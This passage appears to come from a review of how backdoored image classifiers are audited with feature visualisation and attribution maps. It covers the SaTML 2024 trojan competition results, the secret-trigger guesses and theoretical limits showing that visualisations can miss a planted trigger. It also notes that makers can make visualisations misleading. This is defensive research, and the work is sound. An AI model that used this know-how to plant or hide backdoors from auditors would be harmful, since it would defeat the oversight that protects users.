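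For each method, 100 people looked at its ten pictures for each trigger and chose which of eight objects or styles the pictures most resembled. Another 100 people saw the pictures from all nine methods together. Nobody took more than one survey, so what people learned from one method couldn't help them with another. The researchers included an extra question with an obvious answer to identify people who weren't paying attention, and discarded those people's responses.

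The options were images for patch and style triggers, and words for natural-object triggers. The researchers chose wrong options that resembled the trigger in colour or meaning, which made the questions moderately difficult. A person guessing at random would be right 12.5 per cent of the time.

### What people recognised

Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, put the best method's average at 49 per cent. Some of those correct answers must have been lucky. If a share r of the answers came from real recognition and the rest were random guesses, then

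0.49 = r + (1 − r) / 8

and r is about 0.42. The best method therefore revealed the trigger to a reader about two times in five, even though the researchers had told it where to look.

The combined set of pictures did slightly better than any single method, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Casper and colleagues still recommend using several tools, because each makes different assumptions about what an image should look like, and it is hard to predict which will work on a given trigger.

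Only the CPPN class images helped people much in identifying triggers, even though the CPPN and Fourier methods both searched the same network for an image that raises the same logit. A Fourier image that shows no trigger is therefore weak evidence that the class has no backdoor. The CPPN results also show that an ordinary class image can reveal a trigger, although it may miss one for the reasons in the goose example.

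The researchers used existing software for the two versions that visualised inner units, and some of its searches failed, producing plain grey images. These failures may partly explain both versions' low scores.

Casper and colleagues give two other reasons why inner units were less informative than the class logit. A network usually recognises a trigger through a pattern of activity across many units, so the trigger may not show up in any single unit. A set of ten units is also likely to include several that have little to do with the trigger.

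The way they chose the units may also have left out those that respond to the trigger. They ran clean photographs through the network, doubled each unit's activation in the last layer before the logits, and kept the ten units that raised the target logit most on average. The logit is a weighted sum of these activations, so doubling a unit with weight w and average activation a raises it by w × a on average. Suppose a plumage unit has a weight of 1 and an average activation of 0.2 on clean photographs, while a unit for the strawberry patch has a weight of 3 and an average activation of 0.01. Doubling the plumage unit raises the logit by 0.2 and doubling the strawberry unit raises it by 0.03, so the rule would favour the plumage unit even though the strawberry unit has three times the weight.

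No method helped people recognise the styles. Five of the nine methods make a patch or a small masked pattern, which might show only a swatch of a texture. That can't fully explain the result, because feature visualisations fill the entire image, and the researchers let TABOR cover the whole image when it searched for styles. They didn't test FeatureRE, which looks for triggers that change each image differently.

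Casper and various colleagues designed the test and also developed three of the four best methods. The fourth, the CPPN class image, came from other researchers. The test's designers had more reason to get good results from their own methods than from software written by others, so the ranking needs independent confirmation.

### CLIP as a substitute for people

Surveys are slow and expensive, so the researchers also gave the questions to CLIP, with the eight options as its classes. People did better and were more consistent than CLIP.

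The comparison wasn't quite equal, because people saw all ten pictures for a trigger at once and could rely on the clearest one. For the seven methods that don't visualise inner units, CLIP scored each picture separately, and the researchers averaged its confidence in the right answer. Suppose CLIP's confidence is 12.5 per cent for each of nine meaningless pictures and 90 per cent for a tenth that clearly shows a fork. The average is about 20 per cent, although one good picture may be all a person needs. A current vision-language model shown all ten pictures together might come closer to human performance.

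### Attribution maps and an edge detector

Casper and colleagues used the same backdoors to test 16 attribution methods. They pasted the patch triggers into 100 photographs and checked whether each method marked the patch, using the ResNet-50 and a VGG-19 with the same patch backdoors. They scored each method by the correlation between its attribution map and a mask that was 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere.

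For comparison, they also scored an edge detector, which marks outlines in a photograph and ignores the network. Only six of the 16 methods did better on average, five of them by a modest amount. The sixth, occlusion, was the only method that beat the edge detector consistently. It covers one region of the image at a time and measures how much the output changes. Occlusion is known to have trouble with very small features, very large ones and groups of features, so it may do worse on other triggers.

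Occlusion is model-free, meaning it doesn't depend on the network's internal structure. *What Do You See?* (Lin, Lee and Celik, 2021) tested seven methods on 36 backdoored networks, and the only one that highlighted the whole trigger was also model-free.

These results seem to contradict the study of 24 altered networks, in which attribution maps picked out images with a trigger almost perfectly. Three of the four methods in that study (guided backpropagation, integrated gradients and Guided Grad-CAM) were also tested here, and none was among the six of 16 that beat the edge detector.

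Denain and Steinhardt checked only whether a suspect network's map looked different from the maps of normal networks, and a map can look different even if it marks the patch poorly. Casper and colleagues' test required the map to match the patch's position and extent.

Correlation is also a strict measure. If a map marks a tenth of the patch and nothing else, its correlation with the full mask is only about 0.3, even though a person could use it to find the patch immediately. A map with a low score could therefore still help an auditor who has a photograph with the trigger.

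### Four entries in the 2024 competition

The competition was part of SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* lists a $4,000 prize for the best method that beats the 49 per cent record. Each team submitted ten pictures or pieces of text for each of the twelve disclosed triggers, together with its code, and the organisers surveyed 100 people.

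*Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* had predicted that heavily regularised pictures, which are strongly pushed to look natural, would do well because the triggers were things people could recognise. The four featured entries varied widely in how heavily their pictures were regularised.

**Prototype Generation**, by Arush Tagade and Jessica Rumbelow, is the closest to ordinary feature visualisation. It adjusts pixels directly, with small random movements and only a light penalty on fine detail. It makes several pictures at once and rewards differences between them. Adding few assumptions about natural images is meant to reduce the chance of producing pictures that look sensible but don't reflect what the network learned.

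Tagade and Rumbelow had previously maximised the class logit, but found that this hid subtle features, including triggers, behind the class's stronger natural features. They switched to an objective based on cosine similarity, which ignores a vector's length.

A simple case shows how this could help. Suppose a class gives plumage a weight of 2 and the trigger a weight of 3, and the objective compares an image's activations with these weights. An image with 10 units of plumage and no trigger has a logit of 20, while one with 2 units of plumage and 3 of the trigger has a logit of 13. The cosine similarity is 0.55 for the first image and 1 for the second, so the image with the trigger scores higher under the new objective. In practice, natural features still dominated many of the pictures even with the new objective. Tagade and Rumbelow warn that the method may be hard to use for finding triggers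 on a large scale.

**TextCAVs** doesn't make pictures. Nicolson, Gal and Noble (2024), in *TextCAVs*, train a linear map h that converts CLIP's embeddings into activation vectors of the network under study. If t(c) is CLIP's embedding of a word or phrase c, then the network's sensitivity to c for class k is

S(c, k) = wₖ · h(t(c))

where wₖ is the gradient of the class logit. In the last layer before the logits, this gradient is simply the class's list of weights, so the method needs no images after it has learned h. An auditor can test a new suspicion by typing a word.

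Most of the highest-scoring words describe the class itself. When Nicolson and colleagues tested an ordinary ResNet-50, the top words for "bullfrog" were the names of other frogs, toads and turtles. So for the competition, Nicolson subtracted a clean ImageNet network's scores from the suspect network's. In an invented example, "drumstick" scores 5.0 for the drum class in the suspect network and 5.1 in the clean one, while "carrot" scores 2.1 and 0.2. The differences are −0.1 and 1.9, so "carrot" now ranks above "drumstick". The entry showed people the five words with the largest differences for each target class.

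Nicolson and colleagues later tested TextCAVs on chest X-rays. They trained one network on ordinary data and another on biased data, from which they had removed every patient who had a collapsed lung but no support device, such as a tube or pacemaker. Of the 50 sentences to which each network's collapsed-lung class was most sensitive, 13 mentioned a support device for the ordinary network and 44 for the biased one. This suggests that TextCAVs can also expose a misleading cue in the data, although the researchers already knew which cue to look for.

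**FEUD**, from Carnegie Mellon University, combines three programs. The first makes an adversarial patch for the target class and penalises patches that resemble the class itself. In the code published by Moore and Shriver, the user supplies five typical pictures of the class for this penalty. A captioning program based on CLIP then describes the patch, and a diffusion model uses the patch and the caption to draw a more realistic picture.

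**RFLA-Gen2**, from a team at the South Korean university UNIST, builds on the method that retrains BigGAN to produce patches. It also compares how the suspect network and clean networks distribute their predictions, because a backdoor can make the network confuse the target class with ordinary classes that look like the trigger. If a fork trigger leads to "cicada", for instance, the network might also confuse spatulas with cicadas. When the trigger was a natural object, the team checked whether the network classified a generated trigger as one of these classes. The team also trained the generator several times and chose the patches that fooled the network most effectively.

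### A record on known triggers

RFLA-Gen2 came first, followed by FEUD, TextCAVs and Prototype Generation. MIT CSAIL lists RFLA-Gen2 as a new record but doesn't give its score. The other three entries must have scored below 49 per cent. In 2026, Reese and colleagues published FEUD's results for each trigger, and these average 45 per cent.

| Trigger | FEUD's caption, in brief | People who chose correctly |
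|---|---|---|
| Smiley emoji | yellow object with a face | 82% |
| Clownfish | clownfish in water | 92% |
| Green star | green star-shaped object | 45% |
| Strawberry | fruit with a bite taken out | 17% |
| Jaguar | dog in grass with a toy | 13% |
| Elephant skin | plate of food with bananas | 5% |
| Jellybeans | dog in a basket with a cake | 27% |
| Wood grain | birds on a tree branch | 5% |
| Fork | fork on a plate | 85% |
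| Apple | person holding a blue and green object | 3% |
| Sandwich | hamburger with lettuce and tomato | 88% |
| Donut | three donuts in a bag | 76% |

On average, 59 per cent of people identified the patch triggers, 63 per cent the natural-object triggers and 12.5 per cent the style triggers. The figure for styles is what guessing would produce. A backdoor doesn't have to work often to be recognisable. The fork trigger works on only 31 per cent of images, but 85 per cent of people identified it, whereas only 5 per cent identified the elephant-skin trigger, which always works.

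FEUD also did much better on the two patches that work on any image than on the two that work on only one source class. This is consistent with the trouble automated detectors had with single-class triggers, but the two used here, a star and a strawberry, may just be harder to draw than a clownfish.

Three of the scores are well below chance. When a patch resembles nothing in particular, people's guesses should spread across the options. But FEUD's diffusion model turns such a patch into a realistic picture, which can lead people to the wrong option if the caption is wrong. For the jaguar style, the caption described a dog, and the target class, the vizsla, is a breed of dog, so the penalty for resembling the target class was evidently too weak. An auditor could trust a picture like this more than a noisy one, despite having less reason to.

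The averages also depend heavily on which triggers the researchers chose. FEUD's scores range from 3 to 92 per cent, and their spread implies a standard error of about 11 percentage points for an average over twelve triggers. Comparisons between entries are somewhat more reliable because they all faced the same triggers, but a small difference could still disappear with a different set.

A more serious problem is that the entrants knew the twelve triggers while they were developing their methods. UNIST (2024) credits its team's victory partly to careful adjustment of the method's settings. A team that knows the trigger is a clownfish can see which settings produce a clownfish, but an auditor doesn't know what the trigger is and can't adjust the settings this way. The method therefore probably scored higher on the disclosed triggers than it would on unfamiliar ones.

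### Guesses at the four secret triggers

The secret triggers avoid this problem. The organisers disclosed the four target classes but not the objects that triggered them, and offered $1,000 per object, split among the teams that named it. Entrants could use any method but had only one guess per trigger. A fifth entrant, Hieu Minh Nguyen, used SNAFUE. Wrong guesses are in italics.

| Trigger and wrong answer | Attack success | SNAFUE | Prototype Generation | FEUD | TextCAVs | RFLA-Gen2 |
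|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoon → lawn mower | 24.2% | spoon | spoon | spoon | spoon | wooden spoon |
| Carrot → drum | 32.2% | *barrel* | carrot | *basket* | carrot | carrot |
| Chair → coho salmon | 17.6% | *white dog* | chair | chair | chair | chair |
| Potted plant → punching bag | 40.0% | *boxing gloves* | *Christmas tree* | potted plant | potted plant | flowerpot |

Fifteen of the 20 guesses were right. This is better evidence than the survey scores because the guessers had no list of options, and a random guess among everyday objects would almost never be correct. Prototype Generation came last of the four featured entries in the survey, but its developers used it to identify three of the secret objects. But the guessers were experts using their own tools, and they already knew that each trigger was a natural object.

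At least two of SNAFUE's wrong guesses look like ordinary associations with the target class. A barrel resembles a drum, and boxing gloves go with a punching bag. A clean network might make the same associations, so these pictures may describe the network accurately but have nothing to do with the backdoor.

Comparing the suspect network with a clean one can help to rule out such associations. Of the five entries, only TextCAVs and RFLA-Gen2 used a clean network, and only they named all four objects. There would be a one in ten chance of this pattern if clean networks made no difference, so the result is only suggestive. Clean networks were also easy to obtain for the competition, since ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50s are freely available. An auditor examining a supplier's own design, trained on private data, might have nothing comparable.

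### Recognising a trigger and detecting a backdoor

Every question in the surveys had a right answer among its eight options. People never saw pictures from a clean network or a clean class, and they couldn't answer that the pictures showed no trigger. The surveys therefore measure whether people can recognise a trigger in a class already known to have one. They don't show how often people would think a clean class had a backdoor.

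Casper and colleagues point out that forced choices can also make a failed method look successful. TABOR's pictures were essentially noise, but for some triggers the noise may have looked more like the right option than like the others. A person could then pick the right option by choosing the nearest match, without learning what the trigger is.

False alarms would be a serious problem in a full audit of this network, which has 1,000 classes, 16 of them targets of a planted backdoor. If an auditor found a trigger in seven of the 16 and also saw something suspicious in 5 per cent of the other 984, 49 of the 56 classes reported would be false alarms. The auditor could rule out many of these by pasting photographs of the suspected object into other images, but natural weaknesses of the kind that SNAFUE finds would pass that test too.

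Tests of detection are designed differently. The benchmark in *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) uses sets of 320 networks, of which 160 are clean and 20 have each of eight kinds of backdoor. A detector has to classify every network as clean or backdoored, so false alarms can be counted.

*Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025) both detects backdoors and identifies their triggers. For each person a face recognition network is trained to recognise, the method looks for an accessory that makes the network misidentify other people as that person. It flags the network if the accessory works on more than a set share of images, and it counts any extra class it flags as a false positive. The researchers tested it on 50 triggers made from sunglasses, bow ties, fake moustaches, hats and masks in various colours and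 shapes. The search is considerably narrower because a trigger must be something a person can wear on or near the face, a limit that an auditor of a general image classifier cannot rely on.

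## Do the pictures reflect how a network treats real images?

In the surveys of planted backdoors, a person who saw a fork in a picture was right because the researchers had planted a fork. An auditor doesn't know what, if anything, was planted, and must ask whether the network would also respond to a fork in a photograph. Likewise, an auditor who clears a class because its picture shows an ordinary goose is assuming that the picture is a reliable guide to how the network scores other images.

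### Comparing activations layer by layer

Geirhos and colleagues tested part of this assumption on an unmodified InceptionV1. They reasoned that if a synthetic picture of a cat explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate much the same units in the intermediate layers as photographs of cats do. They used class images because it is clear what each unit in the last layer is supposed to detect, which is rarely true of units in the middle of a network.

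They chose ten classes at random and made ten pictures of each with the method from *Feature Visualization*. At every layer, they compared the activations for pairs of images using Spearman's rank correlation. This is 1 if the layer's activations have the same order from weakest to strongest for both images, and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

A correlation means little without something to compare it with, so they also compared photographs with one another. Let v be the average similarity between a class's synthetic pictures and its photographs, u the similarity between two photographs of the same class, and w the similarity between photographs of different classes. The normalised score is

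score = (v − w) / (u − w)

A score of 1 means the synthetic cat is as similar to a cat photograph as another cat photograph is, and a score of 0 means it is no more similar than a photograph of a pizza. For example, if u were 0.40, w were 0.30 and v were 0.31, the score would be 0.1.

The scores were close to zero through roughly the first two thirds of the network. They rose in the last third, but Geirhos and colleagues point out that similar activations near the end can result from different processing earlier. Differences in the earliest layers may be harmless, since a picture can have unnatural colours and still show the right object. The middle layers matter more because they respond to parts of objects, and the synthetic pictures scored little better there. The researchers conclude that these visualisations don't explain how a network processes natural images.

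To check whether any unfamiliar image would fail this test, the team calculated new baselines from two other collections of photographs. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet but is somewhat harder for most networks, and NINCO contains only objects that belong to none of ImageNet's classes. In both collections, photographs of the same class were much more similar to each other than the synthetic pictures were to ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. Ordinary unfamiliarity therefore can't explain the result, although the synthetic pictures may be stranger to the network than anything in NINCO.

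The layout of the pictures may explain some of the gap. The largest layer in the comparison has 802,816 values, one for each unit at each position, so the correlation falls if the same feature appears in a different place. A photograph usually has one cat near the middle, while a class image may repeat eyes and fur all over the frame, so the two could get a low score even if they activate the same units. A version of the test that ignored position would show how much this matters.

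### A trigger would also lower the score

The test is poorly suited to finding backdoors because it compares synthetic pictures with clean photographs. In one planted backdoor, a strawberry made a network label red wolves as geese. A synthetic goose that included a strawberry would activate units that photographs of geese don't, so it would probably score lower than a picture of plumage alone, even though it would be much more useful to an auditor.

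A picture can also pass the test and still mislead. Geirhos and colleagues imagine a unit that seems to detect cows but responds to grass, because every cow in the training data stood on grass. A realistic picture of a cow in a meadow would activate the right units at every layer, but it would not show that the cow is irrelevant.

The researchers recommend using feature visualisation to explore a network but not to confirm conclusions about it. An auditor who sees a strawberry in one of the pictures would then paste strawberries into photographs to test whether they affect the network's output.

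### What the highest-scoring image leaves open

Geirhos and colleagues also asked what an auditor could infer if the search worked perfectly. They treat a unit or class score as a function f that assigns every possible image a value between 0 and 1. The auditor receives the images with the highest and lowest values, along with those values, which is more than most visualisations provide. The auditor may then use any rule to predict f for a new image.

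One rule is always available. If the auditor guesses the midpoint between the highest and lowest values every time, the error can never exceed half the range. The theorem states that no other rule can guarantee anything better, even if the auditor knows that f is a neural network trained in the usual way. If D(x) is the rule's prediction for image x, then for every network f there is another network f′ with the same two images and the same two values for which

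maxₓ |f′(x) − D(x)| ≥ ½ (max f′ − min f′)

The proof compares two simple functions along a gradual change from the lowest-scoring image to the highest-scoring one. The first stays at its minimum until halfway and then climbs to its maximum, while the second reaches its maximum by halfway and stays there. They agree at both ends, so their visualisations are the same, but their values at the halfway image differ by the full range. Any prediction of that value from the visualisations must therefore be wrong by at least half the range for one of the functions. A large enough network can reproduce either function exactly, because both consist of straight segments.

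The same pair shows that the auditor can't even tell whether a new image will score nearer the top or the bottom. Knowing more about the function helps only if the extra knowledge is very restrictive:

| What the auditor knows about the function | Can the two images predict its value elsewhere? | Can they show whether a value is nearer the top or the bottom? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network with ordinary training | No | No |
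| It consists of straight pieces, or only ever rises or only ever falls | No | No |
| It is convex (bowl-shaped) | No, though the error limit may be a quarter of the range | No |
| It can't change faster than a known rate | No | Only if the rate is low |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant | Not in general | Not in general |
| It is a straight line with one input | Yes | Yes |
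| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

An image classifier has many thousands of inputs, so the last two rows don't apply to it. More pictures wouldn't remove the problem because, as Geirhos and colleagues note, two simple functions can have the same five or ten highest peaks but behave very differently near those peaks. For the same reason, the theorem extends to the photographs that activate a unit most.

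### Two networks with the same picture

Suppose two networks calculate their scores for "goose" as follows, where a is the amount of plumage in an image and b the amount of strawberry, each between 0 and 1:

- Network A: score = 10a
- Network B: score = max(10a, 9b)

Both scores peak at 10 on the same picture of a goose in full plumage, and both are 0 on a blank image. For a photograph of a red wolf with a strawberry, a = 0 and b = 1, so network A gives "goose" a score of 0 and network B gives it 9. If both networks score "red wolf" at 6, A correctly answers "red wolf" and B answers "goose". Only B has a backdoor, but the visualisations of the two networks are identical.

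Unlike in the earlier goose example, the search succeeds here and there is no penalty on unnatural images. The trigger is missing from the picture because a strawberry raises the target class's score slightly less than perfect plumage does. The attack can still work, because the strawberry only has to lift that score above the other classes' scores on photographs that contain it.

The auditor could still tell these networks apart by starting the search from photographs of other classes, as Neural Cleanse does. The theorem covers only what can be learned from the function's highest and lowest points, so it doesn't rule out methods that examine the function elsewhere. The auditor can also run any image through the network and read its score, but it's hard to know which image to try.

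The theorem describes the worst case. Geirhos and colleagues leave open how often training produces such misleading pairs, though they argue that their counterexamples are simple enough for ordinary training to learn. But pictures have revealed real triggers in some cases, and Prototype Generation identified three of the four secret objects in the 2024 competition.

The theory also suggests that simpler units should be easier to interpret. The researchers tested this on 84 units of InceptionV1 with measurements of human performance. For each unit, they started a search from photographs that strongly excite it and measured how sharply the gradient turned between the first steps. People did better on units where it turned less, with a rank correlation of −0.36. But a second measure of simplicity, how far the whole search strayed from a straight line, had almost no relation to human performance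 (0.02). The researchers consider the evidence very preliminary.

These problems can arise without anyone tampering with the pictures. A model's maker can also make its visualisations misleading while barely changing its behaviour on ordinary images. Cryptographic theory implies that there are backdoors that no efficient test can detect.

### Predicting activations from pictures and photographs

Feature visualisations can help people predict how a network responds to real images, but they don't guarantee a correct prediction. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) measured how much the visualisations help. The researchers showed people two photographs and asked which one excites a unit of InceptionV1 more strongly. Each person also saw reference images, some that excite the unit very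 strongly and others that excite it very weakly. These were either synthetic pictures or photographs from ImageNet.

In the first experiment, ten people chose correctly 82 per cent of the time with synthetic references and 92 per cent with photographs. Without any references, they were close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. If people either knew the answer or guessed at random, they knew it 64 per cent of the time with synthetic references and 84 per cent with photographs. They were also more confident with photographs, and their correct answers came about 3.7 seconds faster.

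The researchers had intended the photographs as a simple baseline for the synthetic pictures to beat. In a second experiment with 23 people, photographs again did better, and by a wider margin, with 91 per cent accuracy against 72 per cent for synthetic pictures. When people saw only one picture that strongly activated the unit, instead of a full set, accuracy fell to about 73 per cent for photographs and 65 per cent for synthetic pictures. Publications often show just one picture per unit, so their readers may learn less than the main results suggest.

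Knowing about neural networks or having worked with visualisations made no significant difference to how well participants did. It also mattered little whether the units were chosen at random or came from a published selection of especially clear ones. Some participants found the synthetic pictures exhausting to interpret.

Borowski and colleagues made the task as easy as they could by pairing, in each question, one of the photographs that activated the unit most strongly with one of those that activated it most weakly. Less extreme photographs would be harder to tell apart, so 82 per cent is closer to an upper limit than to a typical result.

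The study tested people on photographs because explanations are mostly meant to account for natural inputs. A backdoor audit is an exception, because the clean photographs may not contain the trigger, but a synthetic picture could still show it. The study shows that photographs are a better guide than synthetic pictures to how a unit responds to other clean photographs. Its questions included no triggered images, so it doesn't show which kind of reference would help an auditor more.

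### Predicting what happens when part of an image disappears

Supporters of feature visualisation also argue that it should separate what activates a unit from what merely appears alongside it. The photographs that activate a unit most strongly may all show dogs' faces, which doesn't reveal whether the unit responds to the whole face or only to the eyes. A synthetic picture should contain only what activates the unit.

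Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this claim in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit of InceptionV1 and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different area. The patch lowered the activation as much as possible in one copy and as little as possible in the other. People had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. For example, if they had learned from the reference images that the unit responds to eyes, they should choose the copy in which the eyes are visible.

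The researchers recruited 323 crowdworkers, with 50 in each of five main conditions. Depending on the condition, people saw nine synthetic pictures, nine photographs, a mixture of the two, photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch, or no references at all.

Crowdworkers who saw synthetic pictures were right 67 per cent of the time. Those who saw other kinds of reference were right 66 or 67 per cent of the time, and those who saw no references, 60 per cent. Some may have guessed that covering the main object would matter most, which needs no knowledge of the unit. Two of the researchers answered the questions as experts and also did about equally well with every kind of reference.

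This task is closer to an auditor's work than choosing between two photographs, because an auditor also wants to know which part of an image causes the network's response. With the pictures, people gained only seven points over having no references, and photographs helped about as much. The pictures didn't give the expected advantage in separating causes from coincidences.

### Larger and newer networks

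InceptionV1 dates from 2014, and later networks might be easier to understand. A larger network has room to give each feature its own unit, and one trained on more data tends to make decisions more like a person's. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested whether larger networks or more training data made units easier to understand. Their nine networks ranged from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some had trained on about a million ImageNet photographs, and others had first trained on 400 million images from the internet.

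The task was the same as in the 2020 study. More than 1,900 crowdworkers gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units. With photographs as references, they answered correctly about 80 per cent of the time for every network, and none of the newer networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1. Scores were slightly lower for ConvNeXt and the vision transformers. They fell sharply when the researchers made the questions harder.

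An adversarially trained ResNet-50 produced clearer synthetic pictures than an ordinary one, as earlier research had predicted, but people still did much better with photographs. This gives an auditor some reason to expect more from visualisations of adversarially trained networks, but not enough to rely on them alone.

With synthetic pictures, people tended to do worse on networks that classified ImageNet more accurately. This may be partly because researchers had developed the visualisation method mainly for InceptionV1. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the number of search steps and the reward for variety for each network, but they couldn't reconsider every other choice. A method designed for modern networks might narrow the gap.

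### Tests of more natural pictures

Despite their results, Geirhos and colleagues call feature visualisation a useful tool for studying what a network has learned, and they hope their layer test will help researchers develop more reliable versions. They see two ways forward: networks with a simpler structure, and methods that don't maximise an activation.

VITAL, the 2025 method that matches the activations of real reference images, takes the second approach. Görgün and colleagues tested it on a ResNet-50 with 42 participants, using the same kind of occlusion task as the 2021 study. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for nine inner units and four classes.

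| Method | Inner units | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 95.2 | 100 |
| MACO | 88.9 | 92.9 |
| Fourier | 87.3 | 90.5 |
| DeepInversion | not applicable | 100 |

These scores are much higher than the 67 per cent from 2021, but most of the difference can't be due to better pictures, since even the older Fourier method reached 87 per cent. The questions were probably easier, or the units clearer. If the participants divided the inner units evenly among the three methods, VITAL's lead over MACO is eight answers in 126, which could be chance. The results also lack figures for photographs or for people without references, so they don't show that VITAL beats the baseline that outperformed earlier methods.

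Another study by the same team, with 58 people, included a task more like an auditor's. Participants described a class image in their own words without being told the class. A language model scored each description's similarity to the class name, with 1 being a perfect match. VITAL's median score was more than 0.2 higher than the other methods'. Even its least successful pictures scored near 0.5, compared with about 0.25 for the others.

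The team also checked whether the ResNet-50 classified the images generated for its classes correctly. It assigned only 21 per cent of the Fourier images and 29 per cent of MACO's to the intended class, compared with 99.9 per cent of VITAL's. This can happen because a search that raises one class's logit may raise another's even further. The network classified MACO's image for the Maltese dog, for example, as a silky terrier, with coral reef ranked second. An auditor who saw something odd in that image would have trouble deciding which class the odd feature belonged to.

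The result was similar for inner units. The researchers compared synthetic pictures for 90 units with the 50 photographs that excite each unit most. A Fourier picture excited its unit more than a randomly chosen photograph from this set only about 31 per cent of the time, and a MACO picture 26 per cent, even though both methods search for the strongest possible response. VITAL's pictures did so about 56 per cent of the time, although VITAL does not directly maximise the activation.

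VITAL would probably do well on the layer test too, because its search copies the activations of about 50 photographs in several layers. But some of what appears in its pictures comes from those photographs. Adding 20 photographs of other things to the references for a class reduced the share of pictures that CLIP could recognise from 67 to 47 per cent, while the ResNet-50 still assigned 99.9 per cent of the pictures to the intended class.
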